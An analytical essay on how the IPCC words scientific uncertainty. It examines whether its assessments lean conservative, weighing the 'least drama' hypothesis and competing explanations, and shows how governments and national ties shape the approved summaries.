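In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (2019), Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues tried to measure the tone of AR5's physical science volume by counting its qualifiers. They found 3,191 italicized terms in the two summaries and chapters 2 to 14, of which 1,979 expressed confidence and 1,212 likelihood. They scored opposite terms as equally certain, so "very unlikely" had the same score as "very likely".

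In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the 136 confidence terms were medium or lower, and 58% of the 120 likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". Confidence averaged 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and likelihood averaged 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 6. The Technical Summary and the main text of the chapters had similar averages. In each part, the most certain category on either scale made up at most 8% of the terms. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues concluded that the tone was "remarkably conservative". They attributed it to the IPCC's guidance, the complexity of the subject, and pressure from people who reject climate science.

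The count is useful, but I don't think it supports the conclusion unless "conservative" just means "full of hedges". A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is not being timid if it rains on 70% of such days. To show that AR5 is hedged too heavily, one would have to check how often its "likely" findings turned out to be true, or compare its ratings with an independent assessment of the same evidence. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues instead compared the ratings with the strong scientific consensus that humans are changing the climate. But that is one conclusion, and most of the ratings are about other things, such as rainfall before 1951 or future tropical cyclones in a particular ocean basin. The paper acknowledges this difference.

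The method also leaves out the most certain findings, because AR5 could state findings considered beyond doubt as facts, with no qualifier. This omission is a reason to expect a low average. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues found a qualifier in only 10 of the 19 highlighted boxes in the Summary for Policymakers. They see this as a fault in the IPCC's system and propose a top category for established facts, which seems sensible.

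Another problem is that authors can choose how wide a range to report. AR6's "likely" range of 2.5 to 4°C and its "very likely" range of 2 to 5°C describe the same knowledge of climate sensitivity, but the first would lower the average in a count like this one and the second would raise it. Subdividing a topic also affects the count. AR5 states as a fact that the total human and natural influence on the planet's energy balance is positive, then rates ten separate contributions to it, four with high or very high confidence and six with medium or low confidence. The count therefore includes six weak ratings, even though nobody on the author team doubted the overall conclusion.

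Even where IPCC authors hedged too much, their hedging did not necessarily make climate change look less serious. For example, changing the rating for warming above 4°C from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" would make the report sound more certain and more reassuring.

### How readers understand the terms

Readers can misinterpret the IPCC's likelihood terms if they don't know the definitions. In a study published in 2014, Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages to read sentences from IPCC reports and say what probability the terms conveyed. People tended to give values closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range next to the term, people's answers moved closer to the official meaning, and the pattern was similar across the countries.

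This kind of misreading makes some findings sound weaker. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% will underestimate a finding that the authors considered at least 90% probable. But the same habit makes "very unlikely" sound more probable than the authors meant, which exaggerates remote dangers such as a climate sensitivity above 6°C. Whether the public ends up too relaxed or too worried depends on which sentences it reads. Mastrandrea and colleagues also noted that people may interpret the same term differently when the consequences seem more serious.

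Putting numbers next to the words would be an easy remedy, and its main drawback would be longer sentences in a document that is already hard to read. The InterAcademy Council recommended in 2010 that the IPCC give numbers as well as words, and the IPCC replied that it would display the definitions more often and encourage authors to give more precise figures. In AR5's Summary for Policymakers, the definitions are in a footnote on the first page of text. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues, citing Budescu's study, regard numbers next to the words as an "essential minimum".

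### How confidence and likelihood fit together

In *Treatment of uncertainties in the IPCC*, Jebeile and Drouet (2014) raised a more theoretical objection to having two scales. They argued that confidence and likelihood come from conflicting methods, and asked whether combining them was rationally justified. The statement on climate sensitivity shows why this objection matters.

AR5 stated with high confidence that equilibrium climate sensitivity was likely (at least 66% probable) to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The probability of a value outside that range, and therefore of one above 6°C, is then at most 34%. If a conclusion inherits the confidence of the statement it comes from, this is a high-confidence finding about values above 6°C. But AR5 also stated with medium confidence that the probability of such values was at most 10%, so it is unclear which confidence level applies to them.

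One proposed solution is to attach confidence to the probability statement instead of to the range of values. The two findings are then compatible, because the authors have very good evidence that the probability is below 34% and fairly good evidence that it is below 10%. Authors can be more confident in a vaguer claim than in a more precise one. Mathematically, each level of confidence corresponds to a set of possible probability distributions, and the set for high confidence contains the set for medium confidence. Findings are consistent if a single nested arrangement of these sets can produce all of them.

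In 2017, Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill connected the IPCC's ratings to a formal decision theory in which people with more at stake should rely only on claims that deserve more confidence. A planner with little to lose could use the 10% limit on the chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 6°C, but one responsible for something irreplaceable would have to allow for a wider set of distributions, including some that put that chance much higher than 10%. This gives a practical meaning to medium confidence in a reassuring limit, which the guidance note does not do. However, IPCC authors would have to check that their findings are mathematically consistent, in addition to their existing unpaid work.

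Others would simplify the system instead. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues report that members of the team behind the AR5 guidance proposed in 2017 to replace the confidence scale with five unranked descriptions of scientific understanding (limited, emerging, medium, divergent and robust). They also preferred to give likelihood on its own where a probability was available. That would be easier to read, but it would remove important information. AR5 gave the same likely range for climate sensitivity as the TAR, but Collins and colleagues explained that they had much more confidence in it because they had longer records, better models and a better understanding of past climates. Likelihood alone would not have shown that confidence had grown in the twelve years between the two reports.

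## What "conservative" means and the argument that norms of science produce it

Heavy hedging is only one of at least five things people have in mind when they call the IPCC conservative.

### Five claims under one word

Some critics use "conservative" to mean that the central estimate is too low. In its Third Assessment Report, for example, the IPCC projected an average sea level rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006.

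Others accept the central estimate but think severe but unlikely outcomes get too little weight. In 2005, researchers who had run simplified climate models many times on a network of computers reported a nearly 5% probability that climate sensitivity exceeds 8°C. *Climate change prediction* (2013), by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, notes that AR4 did not explore the consequences of such a high value very far.

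A third complaint is that the IPCC left out a process it knew about. Permafrost, the permanently frozen ground of the far north, holds about 1,672 gigatonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the air. Thawing would release some of it as greenhouse gases, but none of the IPCC's projections up to AR4 included these emissions.

Critics may also mean that the wording is more hedged than the evidence warrants. In its 2012 report on extreme weather, the IPCC warned that even the direction of some changes was uncertain. The climate scientist Michael Mann complained in Scientific American's *Climate Science Predictions Prove Too Conservative* that the report understated scientists' confidence in the link between climate change and heat waves, heavy rain, drought and hurricane strength.

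Finally, authors may demand more proof of an alarming finding than of a reassuring one. Suppose an author team reviews two new studies of equal quality, one halving the estimated ice loss from a glacier and the other doubling it. If the team adopts the lower figure at once but waits for someone to replicate the higher one, it is holding bad news to a stricter standard of proof, even if its published estimate happens to be right.

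Each of these claims needs a different test. Measurements can show that a central estimate was too low, provided that emissions followed the assumed scenario. They can rarely show that a 5% tail should have been 10%, because only one outcome occurs. Readers can find an omission in the chapter but can't determine its net effect from the text, since another omission may cancel it. To show that the wording is too hedged, researchers have to count how often findings rated "likely" came true. An uneven burden of proof may not be visible in the finished text, so researchers have to watch the authors at work or ask them about it.

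Engineers use "conservative" in nearly the opposite sense. A conservative design for a bridge assumes heavier lorries and weaker steel than the engineer expects, and a conservative design for a sea wall assumes a higher sea. By that standard, an estimate at the low end of the evidence is reckless. *Discerning Experts* (2019), a book about how scientists write assessments for governments, deals with the same confusion. *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, a Scientific American article by the same writers, explains that many scientists call an underestimate conservative because it is cautious about sounding an alarm. But underestimating a threat such as a hurricane is not cautious for the people who need time to prepare.

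### Erring on the side of least drama

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer offered the best-known explanation of why IPCC estimates might tend to be too low. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". Brysse and Oreskes study the history of science, O'Reilly is a social scientist who later followed the sixth assessment from the inside, and Oppenheimer is a geoscientist at Princeton.

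Their argument has three premises:

1. Past projections of climate change turned out too low more often than too high.
2. Random errors would have fallen on both sides.
3. Scientists' norms of restraint make them warier of dramatic conclusions than of undramatic ones, which would push estimates down.

Brysse and colleagues concluded that the norms of science probably explain at least part of the tendency towards conservative projections. They presented this as one plausible cause among several and said they were not criticising scientists.

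They supported the first premise with existing reviews by other people. In 2007, Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues compared the TAR's projections with observations and found that temperature was in the upper part of the projected range and that sea level had risen faster than projected. In 2009, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that IPCC projections might have been too conservative about emissions, temperature and sea level. The same year, *The Copenhagen Diagnosis*, an update of AR4 by an international group of scientists, reported that temperature had kept to the projections but that sea level, Arctic sea ice, the ice sheets and rainfall in wet regions had changed faster than expected.

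Brysse and colleagues also looked for exaggeration and found little. In 2010, ten experts with a wide range of opinions on tropical storms reached conclusions close to AR4's, though one conclusion was somewhat weaker. In 2008, James Risbey judged that researchers' use of words such as "catastrophic" and "irreversible" was consistent with the science.

The second premise matters because a general fear of being wrong would give scientists no reason to guess low rather than high. The economist Ross Garnaut, who reviewed climate policy for Australia, had described researchers' reluctance to stray far from the average view, but that would keep estimates close together without lowering them. Brysse and colleagues therefore inferred that scientists fear overprediction in particular.

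For the third premise, Brysse and colleagues pointed to the values that scientists learn, such as objectivity, scepticism, dispassion and moderation. A dramatic result provokes emotion, and most scientists feel that emotion has no place in their work, so they ask for more evidence before accepting such a result. A colleague who seems excitable loses standing. Brysse and colleagues suggested that women may lose more standing for sounding alarmed, because people have long associated good science with supposedly masculine traits, but left this for later research.

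"Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?" uses the dispute over the dinosaurs' extinction as an example of scientific conservatism without political pressure. In the 1980s and 1990s, many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs. One opponent, Anthony Hallam, wrote that it was more satisfying to seek causes among familiar phenomena. The palaeontologist Dale Russell said that colleagues preferred explanations that met a "principle of minimum astonishment". No industry had a stake in the answer. Geologists had distrusted explanations involving sudden catastrophes since the nineteenth century, partly because they recalled miracles and the biblical flood.

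The dinosaur dispute is good evidence that scientists resist surprising ideas, but weaker evidence that they resist alarming ones, because the meteorite posed no danger to anyone alive in 1980. A finding that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by only half a degree would also astonish climate scientists, and they would be sceptical of it for the same reason.

### The 1992 ozone warning and the interviews

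The ozone layer absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. By 1992, scientists knew that chlorine from industrial chemicals destroyed much of the ozone over Antarctica each spring, and they wondered if the same could happen in the north. That January, a NASA research campaign found very high levels of chlorine monoxide, an ozone-destroying form of chlorine, over the Arctic. On 3 February, NASA scientists warned in a press release that a major Arctic ozone hole could develop in the spring.

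The severe ozone loss did not develop, although the chemistry behind the warning was sound. Some of the key reactions take place on the surfaces of cloud particles that form only in extreme cold, and the rest of the winter was warmer than expected.

In response, an editorial in the *Washington Times* accused NASA of raising a false alarm for ideological reasons, and a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal* called the episode a blow to the agency's credibility. Melvyn Shapiro, a scientist at another US government agency, implied that NASA's work was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". In the unusually cold winter of 2010–2011, the Arctic did get an ozone hole comparable to some of those over Antarctica.

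Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. The episode shows that raising a false alarm can harm scientists, and that failing to warn may harm them less. It does not show that anyone later lowered an estimate. Most of the criticism came from the conservative press, so the case illustrates political pressure at least as well as scientific norms.

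Between 2008 and 2011, Brysse interviewed ozone scientists and assessment authors, and O'Reilly interviewed specialists on the West Antarctic ice sheet. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, described a "crying wolf principle" in assessments. He suggested that for many of the IPCC's scenarios, scientists' best guesses were worse than the figures in the report. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who had contributed to the IPCC's second and third assessment reports, thought that each IPCC report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He suggested this was partly because industry groups had vilified Ben Santer after he led the chapter of the second report that attributed warming to human activity.

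Shanklin's remark is the most serious charge in the paper, because it means the authors published milder estimates than the ones they believed. But Shanklin was describing other people's private opinions, and both men came to the subject from ozone research. Several AR4 authors who made the disputed decision to leave rapid ice sheet changes out of the sea level range told O'Reilly that it was the best judgement possible with the information they had.

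### Other explanations for the same lean

Six years before the least-drama paper, James Hansen of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies blamed this conservatism on what he called scientific reticence. *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen 2007) describes his questioning in a lawsuit that car makers had brought against California's air regulator. The car makers' lawyer asked him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. Hansen could not name one on the spot, although many glaciologists had expressed deep concern in conversation and by e-mail.

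Hansen gave several reasons for scientists' silence. Journals accept papers more readily if they are full of caveats. The danger of raising a false alarm feels more immediate than the danger of failing to act on a real threat, just as people prefer a reward today to a larger one later. Another reason was the "John Mercer effect", named after the glaciologist who warned in 1978 that warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and he believed that those who played down the danger found it easier to get funding. After Hansen published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group's research.

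These are one man's experiences, and Hansen admitted that he could not see how to prove that scientists were reticent about sea level. He also wrote that "reticence is fine for the IPCC", because extreme care made its conclusions authoritative. He wanted a separate panel of leading scientists to report promptly in plain language. In *Dangerous Reticence* (2016), Hansen wrote that an anonymous board member of a leading journal had asked for "normative" statements to be removed from a paper on how fast emissions must fall, and had considered the word "dangerous" normative. The paper went to another journal. This episode is evidence of pressure on scientists' wording, but not necessarily on their numerical estimates.

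A different explanation is that authors have to agree on a text. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus leads policymakers to fix on the expected outcome and overlook more extreme possibilities. They compared this with early assessments of the ozone layer, in a passage reprinted in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*. Most researchers had discounted certain reactions on the surfaces of particles, and nearly all the models left them out. Some scientists worried about this omission, but the assessments generally played it down until 1985, when researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole, which those reactions were later found to explain.

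*Discerning Experts* calls this pressure "univocality", the felt need to speak with one voice. The Scientific American article on the book gives an example. Suppose most experts think the answer to some question lies between 1 and 10, but a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone can accept 1 to 10 as possible, so the team reports that range as the consensus and leaves out the 100, even though no one has refuted it.

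This mechanism excludes values that only a minority believes in, so it makes a danger look smaller only when those values are on the severe side. That is often true of climate risks, but not of everything the IPCC assesses. Oppenheimer and colleagues complained, for example, that estimates of the cost of cutting emissions came mainly from models that left out how climate policy can speed up technical progress. That omission would tend to make the costs look too high.

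The IPCC's rules on recording valid dissent should limit this pressure. Even so, Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, then an IPCC vice-chair, conceded to *Scientific American* in 2012 that requiring teams to agree on a text was inherently conservative. Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking* found that observers and participants disagree about whether a consensus statement is the lowest common denominator or captures the full range of expert opinion. It also found that few researchers have systematically studied how authors reach consensus. A 2008 letter in *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report*, called several statements by Oppenheimer and colleagues misleading. One was the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led AR4's authors to understate the risk of a large rise in sea level.

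Other researchers put more weight on contrarians, the people who publicly reject or play down mainstream climate science. Freudenburg and Muselli's *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge* (2010) built on a historian's study of timber estimates for public land in the United States. Industry and the Forest Service had supported research that favoured more logging and hired skilled experts to attack research that did not. The scientists who produced the estimates may not have noticed any bias in their work. Freudenburg and Muselli compared the problem to walking a tightrope, where someone who worries only about falling off on the left is more likely to fall off on the right.

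To test this idea, Freudenburg and Muselli examined how four newspapers reported new climate findings in two periods, the later being 2008. Earlier researchers had found that these newspapers exaggerated scientific disagreement about climate change. The new findings were more than twenty times as likely to suggest that the consensus estimates understated climate change as to suggest that they exaggerated it. Freudenburg and Muselli considered this a hard test because the newspapers were biased against the IPCC. But a newspaper can give contrarians too much space and still prefer alarming discoveries to dull ones, so the ratio may partly reflect what editors like to print.

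In *Seepage* (2015), Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues argued that contrarian ideas influence even scientists who reject them. Stephan Lewandowsky, a psychologist, summarised three mechanisms on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World. Scientists whom critics call alarmist may play down risks to escape the stereotype. Scientists may also wrongly believe that most people disagree with them, because a loud minority gets disproportionate attention. And they may underestimate how much repeated messages affect them, since people generally think persuasion works better on others.

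The team's test case was the slower warming of the early twenty-first century, which contrarians called a "pause". Scientists adopted the word and wrote many papers to explain the slowdown, although they had paid far less attention to an earlier period of unusually fast warming. Richard Betts of the UK Met Office objected that the fast warming after 1992 was unsurprising, because the cooling from a volcanic eruption was wearing off. Lewandowsky replied in *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"* that the team had meant the fifteen years up to 2007, and that the eruption could not fully explain the warming over that period. Even if Lewandowsky is right, the case shows that scientists changed their vocabulary and priorities, not their projections. He accepted that the research on the slowdown was sound and that all of it confirmed continued warming.

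Statistical habits may also make projections conservative. A test can give a false positive (type 1 error), which means finding an effect that does not exist, or a false negative (type 2 error), which means missing a real one. Many researchers accept an effect only if chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 5% of the time. This limits false positives to 5% of the cases with no real effect. But if the data are so noisy that a real effect passes the test only half the time, the false negative rate is 50%, ten times as high.

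In a 2014 paper, William Anderegg and four co-authors argued that climate scientists worry too much about false positives and too little about false negatives. According to *Errors in Climate Science May Hide Real Risks* (2014), a summary from CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, they compared AR4's low sea level range with its exaggerated claim about Himalayan glaciers. Only about 30% of media reports on the sea level range mentioned that it left out some of the behaviour of the ice sheets. Neither case is a statistical error in the strict sense, as the glacier claim came from a bad source and the sea level range from a decision about scope. The 5% threshold also makes benefits as hard to show as harms, so it would be just as hard to show that extra carbon dioxide improves a harvest.

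Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Where the caution comes from | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Least drama | Scientists' own values | Estimates lean low even on subjects with no political opponents |
| Reticence | Reluctance to speak out | Scientists' private estimates are more severe than their published ones |
| Pressure for consensus | The need to agree on a text | Assessments are milder than individual papers, mainly in the tail |
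| Contrarian pressure | Fear of attack | The lean is strongest where and when the attacks are |
| Avoiding false positives | Statistical thresholds | Scientists miss real effects, both harmful and beneficial |

Brysse and colleagues argued against contrarian pressure as the main cause of the underestimates. Attacks on climate scientists were fiercest in the United States, but authors from all over the world write the IPCC's reports, and the underestimates appeared to go back a long way. They did not rule out that the attacks had some effect. In their view, political pressure and scientific values push in the same direction, which makes the pressure harder to resist. This also makes it hard to tell from the reports alone which was responsible.

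### Objections to each premise

The evidence that projections were usually too low is weaker than the number of reviews suggests. Brysse and colleagues admitted that their cases were a small share of all climate projections, and that *The Copenhagen Diagnosis* used much of the same data as Rahmstorf's team. Some of the quantities are also physically connected. The upper ocean had taken up 50% more heat than earlier calculations indicated, and because water expands as it warms, this helps explain why the sea rose faster. If errors were unbiased, the chance that five independent projections would all be too low is 1 in 32, but it rises to 1 in 4 if the five amount to only two independent results.

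These quantities were also not a random sample. Researchers are more likely to write about a projection that failed conspicuously than about one that was roughly right, and Brysse and colleagues noted that their cases involved aspects of climate prominent in public debate. They also mentioned that carbon dioxide emissions had followed the highest scenarios, but scenarios are not forecasts, so this does not show that climate scientists were too cautious about the climate.

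Some of the records were short. Rahmstorf's team compared temperatures over only 16 years, and Rahmstorf recalled in 2015 that natural variability was the first explanation they had given for the rapid warming. A run of warm years can make a good projection look too low, just as the later slowdown in warming made good projections look too high.

The FAR is the clearest counterexample. *Climate predictions and observations* (2008), by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., compared all four assessments with observations and found that the FAR had projected too much warming and too much sea level rise. His *Global temperature trends and IPCC* (2013) put the observed warming at about half of what the FAR had predicted. Stefan Rahmstorf's *Model-data-comparison, Lesson 2* (2008) had already replied that Pielke ignored the uncertainty ranges, and that the FAR's scenario included greenhouse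 gases but not the particles that cool the climate. *Add Frame and Stone to the List of Papers Validating IPCC Warming* (dana1981, 2012) reported on a reanalysis by Frame and Stone, which found that the FAR's projections had been accurate up to 2011.

Rahmstorf's point about particles is fair, but if a missing cooling process excuses a projection that was too high, missing ice processes can excuse one that was too low. The FAR's omission made the future look worse, so omissions don't always make projections less dramatic. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged Pielke's result and based their conclusion on the three later assessments. But scientists valued restraint in 1990 too, and the hypothesis does not explain why the FAR's projection was still too high.

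The second premise, about random errors, is true but leaves out systematic errors that have no psychological cause. If every available model lacks the same process, all the models will be wrong in the same direction, however bold the scientists are. Brysse and colleagues mentioned a version of this themselves. If the climate responds to warming at an accelerating rate, projections based on past behaviour will keep underestimating the response.

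Brysse and colleagues support the third premise largely by inferring motives from outcomes. They recognised that scepticism might apply equally to surprisingly high and surprisingly low results, but answered that the record showed otherwise. Their argument therefore uses the disputed record twice, to show that projections lean in one direction and to show that the norms are one-sided. AR5's range for climate sensitivity fits their argument poorly, because by AR6's standard its lower end was too low and its upper end too high.

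*Discerning Experts* is more cautious about motives. It says that the pressures it describes cannot be confirmed in a particular case without examining that case closely. It found underestimation in assessments of acid rain and the ozone hole as well as the West Antarctic ice sheet, so the pattern extends beyond climate change. It also found no reason to doubt that assessments accurately reflect the views of the expert community, which is hard to reconcile with Shanklin's suggestion that scientists privately expected worse than the IPCC published. If both are right about the cases they knew, assessments differ in how cautious they are.

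### What would count against the hypothesis

Brysse and colleagues allowed for "some individual exceptions", so a single projection that proves too high cannot refute their argument. Researchers could test it more fairly by listing every measurable projection in each report before looking at the results. They would then correct for actual emissions, count connected quantities together, and compare the projections with several decades of measurements. If about as many projections were too high as too low, there would be no tendency to underestimate for the argument to explain.

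Even a clear pattern of underestimation would not show that norms caused it. To test that, researchers could give assessment authors pairs of invented studies that were equally good but pointed in opposite directions, and ask how much more evidence they would want before citing each. Equal demands for both would count heavily against the hypothesis. Researchers could also collect authors' estimates anonymously before the first meeting and compare them with the published ranges. A close match would count against Hansen's reticence hypothesis and against pressure for consensus as explanations. It would not count against the least drama hypothesis, because a norm that scientists have fully absorbed would lower their private estimates too.

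Pielke argues in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that such contrary evidence already exists. He cites a preprint by Galiani and colleagues that found the Summaries for Policymakers more severe than the Technical Summaries. That finding would contradict a claim that the IPCC becomes more cautious at every stage. But if scientists had already played down a danger in their papers or in the chapters, both summaries would understate it too, and comparing them would not reveal the problem.

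## Whether government approval softens or sharpens the summaries

Governments weaken some sentences in the IPCC's summaries and delete others, but the best-documented disputes are mostly about who should cut emissions and how. When researchers scored the summaries of all six assessments for severity, they found a slight lean towards the severe end of the evidence. Many people who call the IPCC conservative think its member governments water down the summaries. Fielder Cook (2023), for example, complained that the latest report played down the risks of climate change, and noted that governments have to approve the summary.

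### The country figures deleted in 2014

In April 2014, governments met to approve the summary of AR5's Working Group III report, which deals with limiting emissions. The draft included figures showing greenhouse gas emissions by region and by national income group. In *The Politics of Approval*, Hughes (2024) links the trouble over income groups to negotiations on the agreement that would follow the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set numerical targets only for developed countries. Many developed countries wanted to reconsider who counted as developed. Some developing countries with growing economies and emissions wanted to keep Kyoto's division, and sorting countries by income threatened it.

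The two sides had already clashed in written comments on the draft. Most of the published comments don't name the country, so Hughes grouped them by the positions that governments take elsewhere. One comment from the developed side complained that the summary omitted a chapter's finding that Asian coal use had driven up global emissions since at least 2001. Another objected to a statement that developed countries bore much of the responsibility for climate change, arguing that developing countries had produced 48% of emissions between 1850 and 2010. China, which the comments do name, said the draft gave too much attention to the years from 2000 to 2010 and neglected historical and per-person emissions.

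At the session, a smaller negotiating group worked on the problem for three days without reaching agreement. Governments dropped the figures, the related paragraphs and the references to that material in the chapters in order to get a summary at all. Opponents of the income groups said policymakers would use the summary in the treaty negotiations. Public reports of IPCC sessions don't attribute remarks in these smaller groups to particular countries, so they show which side objected but not exactly who.

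Hughes counts four deleted figures. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, count three figures and ten panels. They also found that the section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Robert Stavins, who had drafted that section, published the deleted text and a letter of complaint on his blog. Other authors published the deleted figures in *Science*. The material stayed in the chapters, but the summary no longer directed readers to it.

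Political interests clearly deprived readers of useful information here. But the deleted figures showed who emits greenhouse gases, so removing them did not make the projected warming or its effects look milder. This case is therefore poor evidence that the IPCC understates the danger.

A less famous but more relevant deletion was a 156-word box in the draft summary of AR5's Synthesis Report. The box was about Article 2 of the UN climate convention, in which governments commit to preventing dangerous interference with the climate. But a similar box in the summary on impacts, which governments approved the same year, grew from 445 words to 593.

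Governments have also tried to weaken findings about the climate itself. In 2007, China and Saudi Arabia proposed removing "very" from AR4's finding that human greenhouse gas emissions had very likely caused most of the recent warming, or otherwise qualifying it, but the approved summary kept "very likely". At the session on impacts that year, a lead author reportedly walked out after Chinese and Saudi objections had lowered the stated certainty of a finding, although accounts differ. A single government can hold up a sentence, but it may not want to be seen doing so. In 1995, Saudi Arabia withdrew an objection when it faced being the only country named in a dissenting footnote.

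### The Synthesis Report session of March 2023

The approval of AR6's Synthesis Report in Interlaken, Switzerland, is easier to follow, because Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) names the governments that spoke in the main hall. Much of the draft repeated text that they had already approved in earlier AR6 reports, which limited the room for change. Delegates still pushed in both directions, as these examples show:

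| Who | Proposal | Direction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Delete a sentence saying that carbon dioxide was at its highest level in at least 2 million years | Milder | The sentence stayed |
| India | Remove the worst-case scenario from a figure because it was unlikely | Milder | The scenario stayed |
| Saudi Arabia | Add "without additional abatement" to a statement that existing fossil fuel infrastructure would emit too much for 1.5°C | Milder | Delegates accepted it |
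| European Union | Give the best estimate of warming under current policies (3.2°C) as well as the range (2.2 to 3.5°C) | Stronger | Delegates accepted it |
| Switzerland | Call for "deep, rapid, and sustained" emission cuts instead of "strong" ones in a headline | Stronger | Delegates accepted it |
| France and others | Add a figure tracing the steps from emissions to warming | Stronger | Saudi Arabia, India and China blocked it |
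| Denmark, Norway and Germany | State that solar and wind power are now cheaper than fossil fuels in many regions | Stronger on solutions | The authors offered a weaker sentence |

India argued that the sentence about carbon dioxide had no practical message for policymakers. Nineteen governments disagreed, many of them because it conveyed how serious the situation was, and India let it pass. Fifteen other governments supported the figure that France wanted, but three opponents kept it out. Text already in the draft therefore has an advantage over proposed additions, unless its opponents are willing to hold out as they did in 2014. This advantage makes the authors' draft very important, and it doesn't favour mild wording over severe wording.

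Governments had little success changing the confidence ratings. When Ecuador questioned a "high confidence" rating, Hoesung Lee, then the IPCC chair, reminded delegates that the authors were responsible for such ratings.

One exchange concerned a collapse of the AMOC, the ocean current system that carries heat north in the Atlantic, which is an unlikely but very damaging outcome. The draft expressed medium confidence that the system would not collapse abruptly before 2100. A Quaker organisation with observer status said this did not make policymakers sufficiently aware of the danger, and asked for wording that would help countries prepare. The authors replied that they projected a decline, not a collapse, and the approved summary kept the statement. If that wording is too reassuring, the scientists are responsible, because no government in the main hall had asked them to tone it down.

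The session ended two days late, after many delegates from developing countries had gone home. Long sessions favour governments with large delegations, but those include Germany and the United States as well as Saudi Arabia and China. Hughes used the Bulletin's reports to count who spoke when governments approved AR6's three working group summaries. The EU and its members accounted for 24% of the interventions, India for 15%, Saudi Arabia for 11% and the United States for 9%. Three small Caribbean states made another 6%, often to support the authors or stress urgency.

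### What changes between the draft and the approved text

Mach and colleagues compared the drafts that governments received with the approved texts of all eight summaries in AR4 and AR5, which is better evidence of how governments usually change a summary than stories from particular sessions. Every summary got longer, by 17% to 53%. The average for AR5 rose from 8,309 words to 10,518.

The summary of AR6's Working Group III report grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments mainly cut material. But added text can also bury or hedge a message, and Hughes suspects that some governments wanted to make the findings harder to communicate.

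Two politically sensitive passages grew in AR5's physical science summary. The text on the slower warming of the early twenty-first century, a favourite subject of contrarians, went from 54 words to 128, and the text on how much carbon dioxide the world can emit under a given temperature target went from 145 to 275.

Mach and colleagues also examined 886 changes to AR5's summary on impacts. The summary's authors made 598 of them before the session, mostly in response to governments' written comments, and the other 288 came from the session. The team assigned most changes two purposes, such as making a sentence clearer or more rigorous. Adjusting how heavily a statement was qualified accounted for only 5% of the purposes before the session and 6% during it. The most common purposes at the session were making the text more relevant to policy and making its examples more complete, at about 15%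 each.

So most of the changes to this summary had little to do with certainty. The study does not show whether they made climate change look more or less serious, because it categorized them only by the reason for each change. The team was also close to the process, since two of its four members, Mastrandrea and Field, had led the writing of AR5's guidance on uncertainty. The team chose this summary because they knew it best. They published the full list of changes, so an outsider could score each one as milder, stronger or neutral.

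### Whose comments the authors accept

Since IPCC authors make most of the changes before the session, it matters which governments they listen to. For *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) collected all 4,954 government comments on the draft summary of AR6's Working Group III. They excluded spelling corrections, comments from the EU as a bloc, and comments that made several points or covered several passages, which left 3,646. Research assistants compared the draft with the revised text. The IPCC authors had acted on 31% of the comments, and 8% had led them to delete something.

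Crippa and Bayer used the chapter references in curly brackets to link each comment to the authors responsible for that passage. They then tested whether authors were more receptive to the government of the country where they worked. Their model accounted for differences between countries, such as better-staffed ministries, and between passages. The estimated chance of a comment being accepted was 43% when the team had no academic authors from the commenting country, and 63% when about a third of the team was from that country. Because these are model estimates, they don't match the overall acceptance rate of 31%. The chance that a comment led to a deletion rose from 4% to 8%, although the evidence for this was weaker.

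Crippa and Bayer found no clear effect for authors who worked outside universities and research institutes, including those in government ministries. If governments were pressuring authors directly, their own employees should have been the most likely to comply. Crippa and Bayer therefore think that academics favour their home governments to help their careers, for example because governments appoint experts to commissions and decide which research areas get money.

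In an experiment by Crippa and Bayer, 167 current and former IPCC authors each read six invented draft statements, each with an invented government comment, and said whether they would change the text. Academics were no more likely to accept a comment when it came from their own country's government. Crippa and Bayer suggest that authors behave differently when they decide alone and can't appeal to a full report, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. The experiment also had far too few participants to detect a small effect.

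All six comments in the experiment asked for milder or more qualified wording. One proposed changing "high confidence" to "medium-to-high confidence" in a statement about crop failures and deaths from heat. When the comment came from a foreign government, the authors said they would change the text about 54% of the time, which seems quite accommodating. But the experiment can't test the least-drama hypothesis, because none of the comments asked for stronger wording.

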